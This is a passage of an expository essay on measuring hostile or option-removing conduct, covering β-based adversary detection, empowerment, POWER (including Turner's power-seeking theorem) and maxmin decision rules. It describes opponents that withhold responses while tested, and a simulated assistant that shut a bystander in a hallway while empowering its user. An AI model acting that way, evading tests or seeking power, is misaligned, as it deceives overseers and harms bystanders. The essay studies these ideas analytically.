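Ortega and Legg also suggest detecting a response with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They compare rounds in which the player took the same action while using different strategies. For instance, an assessor could look only at rounds in which she pulled arm 1, and check whether the reward was there less often when she always pulled that arm than when she chose by coin flip. If it was, they infer that the machine can spy on her strategy. This inference also requires that nothing else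 changed with her strategy. Friends and foes both respond, so the assessor still needs the sign of β to tell which the machine is.

### Why the size of β is hard to compare

Ortega and Legg's second experiment uses a bandit with four arms whose payoffs follow bell curves, cut off at the ends. The arm with the highest mean, 0.2, has a standard deviation of 1, and the arm with the lowest mean, −0.2, has a standard deviation of 2. The other two arms lie in between. They gave the agent a strong ability to react (α = 30) and varied β from −3 to 3. When β was near zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. When β was negative, the agent had to mix arms. When β was positive, the agent stuck to one arm, but as β increased, it switched to arms with lower means and larger variances.

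The reason is that a widely spread payoff is easier to shift. If the bell curves weren't cut off and she committed to one arm, its mean would move from μ to μ + βσ², where σ is the standard deviation. At β = 1, the steady arm's mean would rise from 0.2 to 1.2, while the most variable arm's would rise from −0.2 to 3.8. At β = −1, they would fall to −0.8 and −4.2. Two actors with the same β can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on how much their behaviour varied to begin with.

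In the third experiment, the agent chooses a straight line that divides 25 points on a grid into two classes, and the environment chooses the correct labels. Her payoff is the number of points she classifies correctly. Ortega and Legg first let her adapt to an indifferent environment, then held her strategy fixed and made the environment hostile. At β = −0.1, the environment shifted one class towards her dividing line, which increased her errors. At β = −1, it flipped the labels, so she misclassified nearly every point. When they let her adapt again, she randomised slightly between lines and did significantly better, because the environment could no longer flip all the labels. With a friendly environment (β = 1), both sides settled on nearly the same labels.

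A β of −1 has a much larger effect in the classifier game than in the two-armed game because the payoffs are larger. In the two-armed game, it can change the odds between two placements by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. In the classifier game, each extra mistake multiplies the odds by 2.7, and payoffs can differ by up to 25 mistakes. If all the payoffs were multiplied by 100, the same behaviour would give a β one hundredth the size. An assessor can therefore compare the sign of β across situations, but can compare its size only where payoffs are on the same scale.

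### Estimating β during play

An assessor rarely has two neat sets of rounds to compare. *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) describes bandits whose "attitude" is a single number, β, and shows how a player can learn it while playing. The assessor starts with a range of beliefs about β and the machine's prior. After each round, she gives more weight to the values that made the observed result likely. She then picks one set of values at random according to her current beliefs and plays the best response to it. This method, *Thompson sampling*, makes her try different possibilities while she is unsure and vary her choices less as the evidence builds up. It assumes that the machine's attitude stays the same.

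Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, used the same two penalties in games with many moves. They extended soft Q-learning, in which a single agent learns by trial and error under one such penalty, to two players. They wanted to build video-game opponents that people could sometimes beat. In one test, a player and an opponent move around a grid of 30 squares. The player gets 1 for picking up an object and loses 0.02 for each step, and the opponent can block the way. The program estimates the opponent's β by finding the value that makes the opponent's moves most likely. In tests with a true β of 5 and of −10, the estimate reached the correct value from three different starting guesses. Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that, against an opponent with a fixed β, the average error from using the estimate shrinks towards zero.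 They can't guarantee this if the opponent's β keeps changing.

Those opponents followed the model exactly, so the test shows only that the program can recover a β that exists. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that when an opponent follows some other rule, the program settles on whichever β imitates that opponent best. They also assume that an opponent with no attitude would choose all actions equally often. This assumption would give wrong estimates even for the two-armed machine. If the player always pulls arm 1 and the machine is indifferent, the reward is there 40% of the time. An assessor who expected 50% would estimate β at −0.41 and call the machine mildly hostile. If the player always pulled arm 2, the same assessor would call it mildly friendly. The rounds with the coin are useful because they reveal the machine's prior.

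A learner that ignores how another party might respond to its choices can do badly. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent enters one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the first room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past ones and puts the reward in that box. In the second, a foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. In the third, the reward is placed at random. The agent should stick to one box with the friend and choose randomly with the foe. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) reports that ordinary Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is without modelling an opponent, fails to get the best results when an adaptive adversary controls the reward.

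People pick up on such responses to some extent. Philippe, Janet and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others*, had 31 people choose repeatedly between a red card and a black card. Participants won if the other player chose the same colour. They thought the other player was a person, but it was an algorithm that switched, without notice, between trying to match their choice and trying to avoid it. A cooperative partner tends to keep the same card after a match and change after a mismatch. When the algorithm had just done this, participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat their own last choice. Having just won made them about 16 points more likely to repeat it, so they relied more on their own results than on signs that the other player was cooperating. The model that best predicted their choices made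 separate predictions for a cooperator and a competitor, and adjusted the weight on each during the game.

Estimates of β can also be biased. *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* (Son and Yoo, 2026) reports an experiment in which players chased fleeing prey on a screen alongside a computer-controlled character. Players first watched the character move, judged whether it was cooperative, and decided whether to speed it up or slow it down. Sometimes the character then became more competitive than it had seemed, and after such a betrayal players overestimated its competitiveness in the next round. Unexpected help produced no matching bias towards trust. The bias after betrayal disappeared as soon as the betrayals stopped, but an affected party who acts as her own assessor while betrayals continue is likely to estimate β too low.

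### Harm that does not respond

The definition handles fixed hazards well. A pothole damages every van that hits it, but it doesn't move to the road the courier prefers, so its β is zero. Yang and Parasuraman would class it as an adversary, and researchers who study bandit problems also use the word more broadly. They call an opponent an *oblivious* adversary if it fixes all the rewards before the game begins, regardless of what the player will do. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014) distinguishes this from a *reactive* adversary, which sets the reward in each round according to the player's actions in that round and a fixed number of earlier ones. By Ortega and Legg's definition, an oblivious adversary is indifferent.

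That verdict is less convincing when a person is responsible. Someone who poisons every well in a district does the same harm whichever well the villagers use. If the trader blocks the square every day, he too does the same harm whatever the other trader does. In the model, such habits are part of the prior, and β measures only departures from it. A man who is always hostile to everyone therefore counts as indifferent, while one who is usually harmless but occasionally targets a particular person counts as an adversary.

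More data won't necessarily help, because the prior and β can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that blocking the square costs the other trader 5 whatever she does, and that he blocks it on half the days. He might be indifferent to her losses and block it half the time out of habit. Or he might have a β of −0.5 and a prior of blocking it on about 8% of days. His behaviour would be exactly the same in either case. To tell which is true, the assessor needs her to try strategies under which blocking would cost her more or less than usual, for example by selling from home on some days.

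*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) reaches a similar limit with a different model. It looks for upcoding, where organisations report patients as sicker than they are to get larger payments, in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The data can narrow the estimate of how strongly each organisation tends to exaggerate but can't determine it exactly. They are enough to rank the organisations if gaming explains all the differences between them, which is a strong assumption because some may provide better care. The paper recommends first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

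A harmful response doesn't always come from an opponent. An angler who fishes the same pond every day catches less than if she spread her visits over several ponds. Being predictable reduces her catch, just as it would against a foe, and a program that fitted β to her catches would give a negative value. A response before her first visit might point to an opponent, since fish stocks fall only after she has taken fish, whereas someone who knew her plans could act earlier. A delayed response doesn't rule out an opponent, because the foe in the gridworld also reacts only to past choices.

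Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a more helpful criterion in *Discovering Agents*, where they define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If the courier fitted her van with a safe that no thief could open, thieves who found out would stop waiting for her. The potholes would stay where they were, and the pond would keep losing fish whatever happened to the catch. An assessor could therefore require both that the harm follows the affected party's strategy and that the actor would behave differently if the harm no longer achieved anything. Testing the second condition means changing what the actor's behaviour achieves, which may be difficult outside a laboratory.

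### Rivals who respond for their own reasons

Meeting both conditions still doesn't distinguish hostility from self-interest. A goalkeeper who dives towards a striker's favourite corner lowers her payoff by responding to her strategy, and would dive elsewhere if that worked better, but his aim is to save the penalty. The competitive character in Son and Yoo's game is similar. At the competitive extreme, its rule is to get closer to the prey, with no separate aim of keeping the prey from the player.

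The weight w from the previous section makes the problem precise. Suppose the actor tends to choose whatever raises his own payoff plus w times hers, and a positive number λ measures how closely his choices follow that sum. In Ortega and Legg's form, his strategy is

P(z) = Q(z) e^(λ(U_A(z) + wU(z))) / N,

where U_A(z) is his own average payoff. In a strictly competitive game, his payoff is a constant minus k times hers, for some positive k. The constant cancels out, so β = λ(w − k).

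Suppose the two-armed machine has an operator who gains 1 whenever the player misses the reward, so k = 1. An estimated β of −1 then fits three kinds of operator equally well, however many rounds are played: one who doesn't care about her (w = 0, λ = 1), one who wishes her harm but follows his preferences less closely (w = −1, λ = 0.5), and one who wishes her mildly well but follows his preferences more closely (w = 0.5, λ = 2).

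The assessor has to break the link between the player's loss and the operator's gain, for example by paying him the same fee whether she wins or loses. His own payoff then no longer affects his choice, and β = λw, so β and w have the same sign. If the reward still moves away from whichever arm she favours, greed can't be the reason. He may take time to drop an old habit, so the assessor should ignore the first rounds after the change and have her switch arms more than once.

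A negative β shows that the actor's conduct works against the affected party's choices, which is enough reason for her to stop being predictable. It does not establish whether he should be called an adversary, because that depends on what he would do if he gained nothing from her losses.

### Opponents who hold back

An opponent who suspects a test can avoid responding until the stakes are higher. If a machine kept to its prior for 1,000 rounds with small prizes and moved the reward only when the prize was large, its estimated β would be zero until then. A longer test doesn't help if the opponent will wait longer than the assessor.

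An opponent can also make himself harder to detect by responding only some of the time. Suppose that a machine has a β of −1 in one round out of ten, chosen at random, and otherwise keeps to its prior. If the player always pulls arm 1, the reward is there 38% of the time instead of 40%. The log-odds shift by only about 0.09, and an 80% chance of detecting that shift would require about 9,000 rounds in each set. But an opponent who responds this rarely also does much less harm. He does best by saving his responses for the rounds that matter most to the player, so an assessor should look at those rounds separately instead of averaging over all of them.

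She can also make the important rounds harder to recognise. If the courier sends valuable parcels in the same plain boxes as cheap ones, a thief who waits for a valuable load can't tell which loads to rob. He must either rob ordinary loads, which gives her the data she needs, or leave most of the valuable ones alone.

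## Judging conduct when the affected party's goals are unknown

An assessor can estimate β only if they know what the affected party wants. If they don't, they can still count the things the affected party is able to do, as the park-keeper could count the open gates. Researchers who build robots and game characters have made this kind of counting precise.

### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is an engineer's term for the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through a line to a receiver. Here the sender is the agent now, the receiver is the same agent a little later, and the line is the world in between. If A is what the agent does and S is what it later perceives, its empowerment is

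E = max I(A; S),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions.

When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent's actions can produce, as Salge and colleagues (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Suppose a tenant can reach eight rooms of a house, and her landlord closes off four of them. Her empowerment falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The loss is the same whether the closed rooms hold everything she owns or are empty, so an assessor can calculate it without knowing what she wanted. Any halving lowers empowerment by 1 bit, so closing 500 rooms out of 1,000 counts the same as closing one out of two.

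When actions have uncertain results, her empowerment depends on how reliably she can choose where she ends up, as well as on how many places she can reach. Suppose a lift has two buttons for two floors. If it always goes to the right floor, the buttons give her 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, they give her 0.53 bits. If it picks a floor at random whatever she presses, they give her none. A landlord who tampers with the lift in either of these ways therefore lowers her empowerment, even though she can still end up on either floor.

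The assessor has to decide how far ahead to look, because a locked gate four moves away does not affect a calculation that covers three. The assessor also has to decide which outcomes count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the landlord cuts off the heating and the assessor records only which of the eight rooms the tenant is in, she still has 3 bits of empowerment. If the assessor also records whether the room is warm or cold, her possible outcomes fall from 16 to 8, and she loses 1 bit. Choosing a sensor sensibly therefore requires some idea of what she cares about.

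### Opponents that take options away

Guckelsberger and colleagues turned the measure into a rule of conduct for the opponents in their dungeon game. On each turn, the opponent picks the action with the highest value of

α_A E_A + α_P E_P + α_T E_T.

E_A is the opponent's own expected empowerment and E_P is the player's. E_T is *transfer empowerment*, which measures how much the opponent's actions can influence what the player later perceives. The default weights are 0.5 for α_A, −0.5 for α_P and 0.1 for α_T, so the opponent gives equal weight to keeping its own options and removing the player's. The third term keeps the opponent within reach of the player by leading it to choose positions from which it might be able to restrict the player later, even if it can't now.

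The opponent calculates all three quantities with a three-step lookahead. It calculates the player's empowerment in the states its own action could lead to, because the player moves next. It then considers every move the player could make, treating them as equally likely, and calculates its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in the states that follow.

A wounded character can often move as freely as a healthy one for the next three steps, so the calculation would miss the harm. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail more often as health fell, so that a character with half its health left succeeds half the time. An assessor who looks only a short way ahead can also miss slow harm, such as a poison that takes a week to work.

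In the first experiment, a wall with a small gap at each end divides an arena in two. The opponent can attack from a distance and starts on the other side of the wall from the player. With the default weights, it stays in its own half, where it has room to move, and shoots the player only if the player enters. The researchers call this opponent an opportunist. They then changed the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and cut the weight on the opponent's own empowerment to 0.1 (or 0, according to the figure caption). The opponent became a "daredevil" that gave up its own safety to chase the player.

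These weights work like w, the weight on the other party's payoff. Leaving transfer empowerment aside, the opportunist will give up at most 1 bit of its own empowerment to take 1 bit from the player, while the daredevil with a weight of 0.1 will give up to 10. A bit may be worth far more to one side than to the other, even though measuring both sides' empowerment in bits makes the ratio look easier to interpret than a ratio of profits to lives.

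The second experiment takes place on a platform surrounded by lava. An opponent that can only move closes in on the player and blocks the way. One that can also push shoves the player into the lava and blocks every route back. When the researchers give this opponent the ability to heal the player, it still pushes the player into the lava, but heals the player just enough to prevent death, leaving too little health to return to the platform. It keeps the player alive because being able to control the player adds to its own empowerment. When the researchers reduce the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it lets the player die.

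An assessor who judged the healing by itself would probably count it as help, since a dead player has no options. The healing looks hostile only as part of a longer sequence that began with the push. The same experiment shows why a loss of options can't establish hostility. When the researchers put a single recharging tile on the platform, the opponent took it when its own health ran low and pushed the player off if necessary. An opponent with no weight on the player's empowerment might well have done the same. To tell the two apart, the assessor would have to see the opponent give up some of its own options to reduce the player's.

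In the third experiment, the opponent stepped on triggers that fired turrets at a player some distance away, and picked the right trigger as the player moved. When the player came closer, the opponent left the triggers and attacked directly. When it had less health to lose, it stayed where it was and shot.

Guckelsberger and colleagues' study was qualitative. They chose the scenarios that produced the biggest differences in behaviour and described what they observed. They left a quantitative test for later, so they had no win rates, player ratings or measured comparison with an ordinary opponent. The scenarios show that a rule for removing options can produce behaviour that observers recognise as hostile, but not how reliably it does so or how much it reduces the player's chances of winning. They also don't support the reverse inference, that someone who removes another person's options is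 probably hostile. The researchers expected the rule to work in games where progress towards a goal brings more options and influence, which they believe is true of most games.

### Averaging over possible goals

Empowerment treats every distinguishable outcome alike. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The assessor assigns a probability to each goal the affected party might have, works out how well she could do if she pursued it perfectly, and takes the average. In symbols,

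POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R gives the payoff of each state under one possible goal. V(s) is the largest total payoff she could collect starting from state s, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, for some γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because she can't change the state she starts in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

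Suppose the payoff of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the tenant can go to any open room at once and stay there. With n rooms open, her POWER is the expected value of the highest of n such numbers, which is n/(n + 1). This gives ½ for one room and ⅔ for two, the values that Turner and colleagues use in their example. Closing four of the eight rooms lowers her POWER from 8/9 to 4/5.

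| What the tenant can do | Places she might end up | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among eight rooms | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Choose among four rooms | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Choose between two floors | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Choose between two floors, with a lift that errs one time in ten | 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Press a button in a lift that picks one of two floors at random | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
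| Stay in one room | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both measures rank these cases in the same order, but POWER falls faster as the options run out. Closing four rooms out of eight lowers POWER by 0.09 and closing one out of two lowers it by 0.17, although each lowers the other measure by 1 bit. POWER seems closer to how people feel about being shut in.

The size of the loss depends on which goals the assessor considers likely. Suppose the tenant wants to be in one particular room and scores 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the assessor thinks each of the eight rooms is equally likely to be the one she wants, closing the door lowers her POWER from 1 to 0.5. If the assessor is 90% sure that the room she wants is still open, her POWER falls only to 0.9. Turner and colleagues point out that, under some assumptions about which goals are likely, even a dead end that nobody can leave can have the most POWER.

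Closing a door can't raise the tenant's POWER, whatever she wants, because the best of four rooms can't be better than the best of all eight. The goals we assume for her affect only the size of the loss. They matter more when an actor exchanges one set of options for another, for example by moving her to a different house. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates a theorem by Turner and colleagues about such cases. If the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, the first state gives at least as much power under "most" goals. Here "most" means that, whatever goals we start with, if we shuffle which outcomes have which payoffs, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller one. This tenant's goals may still be among those that favour the smaller house.

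### Power among several players

The definition needs changing when what the affected party can achieve also depends on other people's choices. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021; the usernames of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner) defines a player's POWER as the best expected payoff the player could get if everyone else kept to their present strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. An assessor could then judge an actor's strategy by how much it lowers the affected party's POWER compared with some other strategy.

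The main result is that in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player could keep their current strategy, so their POWER is at least their current average payoff, and those averages add up to c. The totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

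Matching pennies shows why the total can exceed c. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, c is 1. When Alice and Bob both toss coins, neither can expect more than ½, and their POWER adds up to 1. But suppose both always play heads. Alice wins every round, so her POWER is 1. Bob could win every round by changing to tails, so his is also 1 and the total is 2.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this makes total power greatest when everyone plays badly, even though bad play can't make everyone better off in a constant-sum game. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total. Turner replied that a player's mistakes do give the others more opportunities. If so, someone's POWER may fall simply because her opponent has stopped making mistakes. For example, a chess player who takes lessons leaves his rivals fewer ways to beat him, but few people would call that hostile.

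Stavrianos added in the same discussion that improving your play has no effect on your own POWER and lowers your opponents'. The first claim follows from the definition, but the second isn't always true. Suppose Alice tosses a coin while Bob always says heads. She notices and starts saying heads too, so she now wins every round instead of half of them. Bob's average score falls by ½ a round, yet his POWER rises from ½ to 1, because he could now win every time by saying tails. An assessor who relied on POWER would conclude that Alice had done him a favour, but that is true only if he notices the change.

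midco and TurnTrout also suggest a broader principle, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They proved only the constant-sum result and offered the principle as a conjecture for other games.

### When having fewer options is better

If removing a person's options is a mark of an adversary, adding options should be a mark of a friend. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants on this principle. They used *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions and her later situation, calculated from how she actually behaves rather than maximised over every way she could behave. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored about 91 with such an assistant and about 69 with one that acted at random.

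Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward a person can expect, averaged over her possible goals. The proof requires that her goals be spread evenly over everything that could happen, that every state be reachable, and that the calculation extend far enough into the future. It does not establish a lower limit for a person who has one particular goal. The experiments involved no real people.

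They acknowledge that maximising someone's options can conflict with what she wants. Having a child, for example, rules out many of the holidays a couple used to take, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them having one. They also note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that restricts people, which someone might use against political opponents. An assessor who relied on the reversed measure to identify adversaries would have to count a fertility clinic as one, because it helps people have children and so reduces their options.

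POWER has the same problem, because removing an option can never raise it. Suppose a tenant who wants to stop drinking asks her landlord to lock the cellar. By either measure he has harmed her, even though he did what she asked. An assessor can avoid this mistake by checking whether the affected party requested or accepted the restriction. This check still ignores the landlord's motives, but it reintroduces some information about the tenant's goals.

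Having fewer options can also change how other people behave. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the comments on the multi-player definition, Turner mentions that a driver can force the other to swerve by convincing him that she will tear off her steering wheel. If someone bolted her wheel in place and the other driver saw it, she would lose an option and win the game. The multi-player version of POWER doesn't capture this effect because it holds the other driver's strategy fixed.

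Effective empowerment does not count options that a person never uses. If the tenant had always divided her time evenly among the four rooms that are still open, her effective empowerment would be 2 bits both before and after the landlord closed the door. This result makes sense if she had no interest in the other four. But she might have stayed out of them because he had threatened her, and then the assessor would need to know how she behaved before the threat.

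### Options that are worth nothing

A landlord can also take away everything the tenant wants while leaving her with as many options as before, or more. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines two ways this can happen. The landlord can give her influence over things that don't matter to any goal she might have, or change which action leads to which outcome, so that whatever she tries to do, something else happens.

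They compare empowerment with *individual power*, a measure by Heitzig and Potham based on whether a person would get what she was trying to get. The assessor lists the goals she might have, and estimates for each goal g the probability C_g that she would attain it if she pursued it in her usual way. Her individual power is

log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is at least 1, and a larger value gives more credit for goals she can attain reliably. If she can certainly attain eight different goals, she has 3 bits. If she can't attain any of them, the sum is zero and her individual power is minus infinity.

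Suppose the tenant's lift serves eight floors, and her goal could be to reach any one of them. The landlord could close four floors. He could rewire the buttons so that each one leads to the wrong floor, while she still trusts the labels. Or he could close four floors and add 60 stops that open onto broom cupboards.

| What the landlord does | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, if every stop has a random payoff | Individual power (bits) |
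|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Closes four floors | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Rewires every button | 3 | 0.89 | Minus infinity |
| Closes four floors and adds 60 cupboards | 6 | 0.98 | 2 |

Rewiring the buttons leaves her empowerment and POWER unchanged because both measure what she could do if she made the best use of the new wiring. The cupboards double her empowerment. They also raise her POWER, unless the assessor gives them a payoff of zero, in which case her POWER falls to 0.80.

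An assessor can still treat low empowerment as evidence that the tenant is restricted, but can't use high empowerment to clear the landlord. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that a person who can reliably attain many mutually exclusive goals must have correspondingly high empowerment, but that the reverse doesn't hold. If the tenant has only 1 bit, she can reliably reach at most two of the eight floors, but even with 6 bits she may be unable to reach any of them.

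The measures also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments without the irrelevant options or the switched outcomes. They scored each state by its empowerment, individual power, and how much a person's behaviour would reveal about her goal. The scores were correlated, but they gave the same best state only about half the time.

Individual power avoids these failures by requiring a list of the person's possible goals and a model of how she pursues them, so it suits an assessor who knows something about her goals but not everything. This is common. The landlord, for example, may not know which floor his tenant wants, but he can be fairly sure the tenant wants a space large enough to use.

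### Helping one person at another's expense

Even a good measure of one person's options can be misleading when someone else is affected. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, put two simulated people and an assistant in a small grid. They trained the assistant to increase the options of one person, the user, without regard for the other, the bystander. The two people weren't competing, since each got a separate reward for reaching the goal square and both could stand on it at once.

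In one layout, the user started trapped in a corner. The assistant let the user out by pushing a box to one side, which shut the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way, and it never pulled the box back. Yang and colleagues got the same result with four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the number of squares within reach, and the variance and entropy of where the user might end up. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The bystander may simply have been in the user's way, since the two couldn't pass through each other.

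The researchers then moved the goal and a key around the first layout to make 110 versions. Under the empowerment objective, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from blocking it with the box. But the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version, so the 96% rate applies to one kind of maze. Yang and colleagues say the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

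They also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user, whom the assistant was supposed to help, earned significantly less reward.

The first assistant resembles the opponents in the dungeon game if it is judged only by the bystander's options. Its conduct is also adversarial under the definition by Rehák and colleagues if options serve as the payoffs, because moving aside would have left the bystander much better off without making the user worse off. But the assistant gave nothing up by pushing the box, so complete indifference to the bystander is enough to explain its conduct. An assessor could test this by changing the layout so that shutting the bystander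 in also reduced the user's options. An indifferent assistant should then leave the hallway open, while a hostile one might still block it.

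## Choosing as if the other party meant harm

The bystander in the hallway may have to choose a route before anyone can find out whether the assistant is hostile. She can choose without a theory of its aims if she knows what it can do and how each result would affect her.

The market traders are a simpler case. Suppose the affected party must decide, the night before a fair, whether to rent a stall at it. If she rents the stall, she will earn 10 if the road is open and 0 if the other trader blocks it. If she sells from home, she will earn 4 whatever he does. She doesn't know what he wants, and if pressed she would guess that the road is equally likely to be open or blocked. On that guess she would earn 5 on average from the stall, so she would rent it if she trusted the guess and cared only about her average earnings.

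### The worst-case rule

The statistician Abraham Wald set out a more cautious rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. If d is one of her options, a is one of the other trader's possible actions and U is her payoff, she picks the d with the highest value of

min U(d, a),

where the minimum is over everything he could do. The stall's worst result is 0 and the worst result of staying at home is 4, so she stays at home.

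To apply the rule, she needs only her own payoffs and a list of his possible actions. But the rule doesn't account for how likely each action is or how much she gives up by guarding against it. She would stay at home even if the fair could earn her 1,000 and he had blocked the road once in twenty years. Her choice also depends heavily on the list. If he could block her street too, leaving her with −1 at home, she would go to the fair under the same rule.

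### A range of probabilities

A less extreme rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They replace the single guess with a set C of probability distributions, and value an option f at its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], for P in C.

If she thinks the chance of an open road is between 30% and 70%, the stall is worth 3 and she stays at home. If she narrows the range to between 45% and 55%, the stall is worth 4.5 and she rents it. The rule becomes Wald's when the set contains every probability, and ordinary expected utility when it contains only one.

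Gilboa and Schmeidler listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if using such a set. They did not have to assume that people actually have one in mind. The new condition was *certainty independence*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets the option she chose or a fixed sum that is the same for every option. The coin toss must not change which option she prefers. Expected utility theory requires this even when another gamble replaces the fixed sum. The weaker condition covers only fixed sums because a second gamble, unlike a fixed sum, might offset the uncertainty in the first.

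Another condition, *uncertainty aversion*, requires her to welcome such offsetting. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008) describes two urns from a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. If the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet that pays 10 on red is worth 3 under the maxmin rule, and so is the same bet on black. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets counts, she has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the combination is worth 5. A coin toss protected the player against the two-armed machine in the same way.

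### Penalties instead of a fixed range

A set of probabilities has a sharp edge. If the range is 30% to 70%, a probability of 30% counts fully and one of 29% doesn't count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the edge with a penalty c(p) that can rise gradually:

V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }.

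The minimum is now over all probability distributions, but it rarely falls on a heavily penalised one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the case where the penalty is zero for distributions in C and infinite for all others.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used one penalty of this kind in 2001 to study how people plan when they don't fully trust their model of the economy. Their penalty is θD(p‖q), where q is the person's best guess, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and θ measures how much the person trusts the guess. (Ortega and Legg's β is −1/θ.) The minimum then has a simple form:

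V(f) = −θ log E_q[e^(−u(f)/θ)].

For the stall, q is the even guess. With θ = 10, the minimum occurs where the chance of an open road falls from 50% to about 27%. The stall would then earn 2.69 on average, and adding the penalty of 1.11 gives 3.80, so she stays at home. With θ = 20, the chance falls only to about 38% and the stall is worth 4.38, so she rents it. She switches from staying at home to renting when θ reaches about 12.2.

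| How she chooses | Value of the stall | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even guess | 5 | Fair |
| Lowest value, chance of an open road 45% to 55% | 4.5 | Fair |
| Penalty weight of 20 | 4.38 | Fair |
| Penalty weight of 10 | 3.80 | Home |
| Lowest value, chance of an open road 30% to 70% | 3 | Home |
| Worst case | 0 | Home |

The penalised rules satisfy only a weaker form of certainty independence. Suppose θ is 10 and a coin toss decides whether her choice counts or she gets nothing. Renting the stall then amounts to an even chance of 5 or 0, which is worth 2.19, while staying at home is worth 2. She now prefers the fair, although she preferred home when her choice counted for certain. The weaker condition rules out a change of mind when only the fixed sum she gets if her choice doesn't count changes. If that sum were 10 instead of nothing, both values would rise by 5 and she would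 still prefer the fair. A person who follows this rule becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, which seems realistic.

Strzalecki proved that some well-known conditions on preferences single out Hansen and Sargent's penalty, though Maccheroni and colleagues had doubted that any meaningful condition would. The most important of these conditions is the *sure-thing principle*. If two options pay the same amount when some event doesn't happen, the principle requires that this amount not affect the choice between them.

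A more recent rule combines the set with the penalty. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* starts from a set of models that the chooser takes seriously and penalises other distributions by their distance from the nearest model in the set. Suppose she takes seriously any probability from 40% to 60% that the road is open. The stall is then worth 4 under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but 2.91 if she also allows for error in the range itself, using a Kullback-Leibler penalty with a weight of 10.

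### Where the hostility is

Each of these cautious rules can be read as a game against an imaginary opponent, whom decision theorists call Nature. The chooser moves first, then Nature picks the action or probabilities worst for the chooser. Under the maxmin rule, Nature can pick freely from the set C. Under the penalised rules, as Strzalecki explains, Nature can pick any distribution but incurs a larger penalty for one further from the chooser's best guess.

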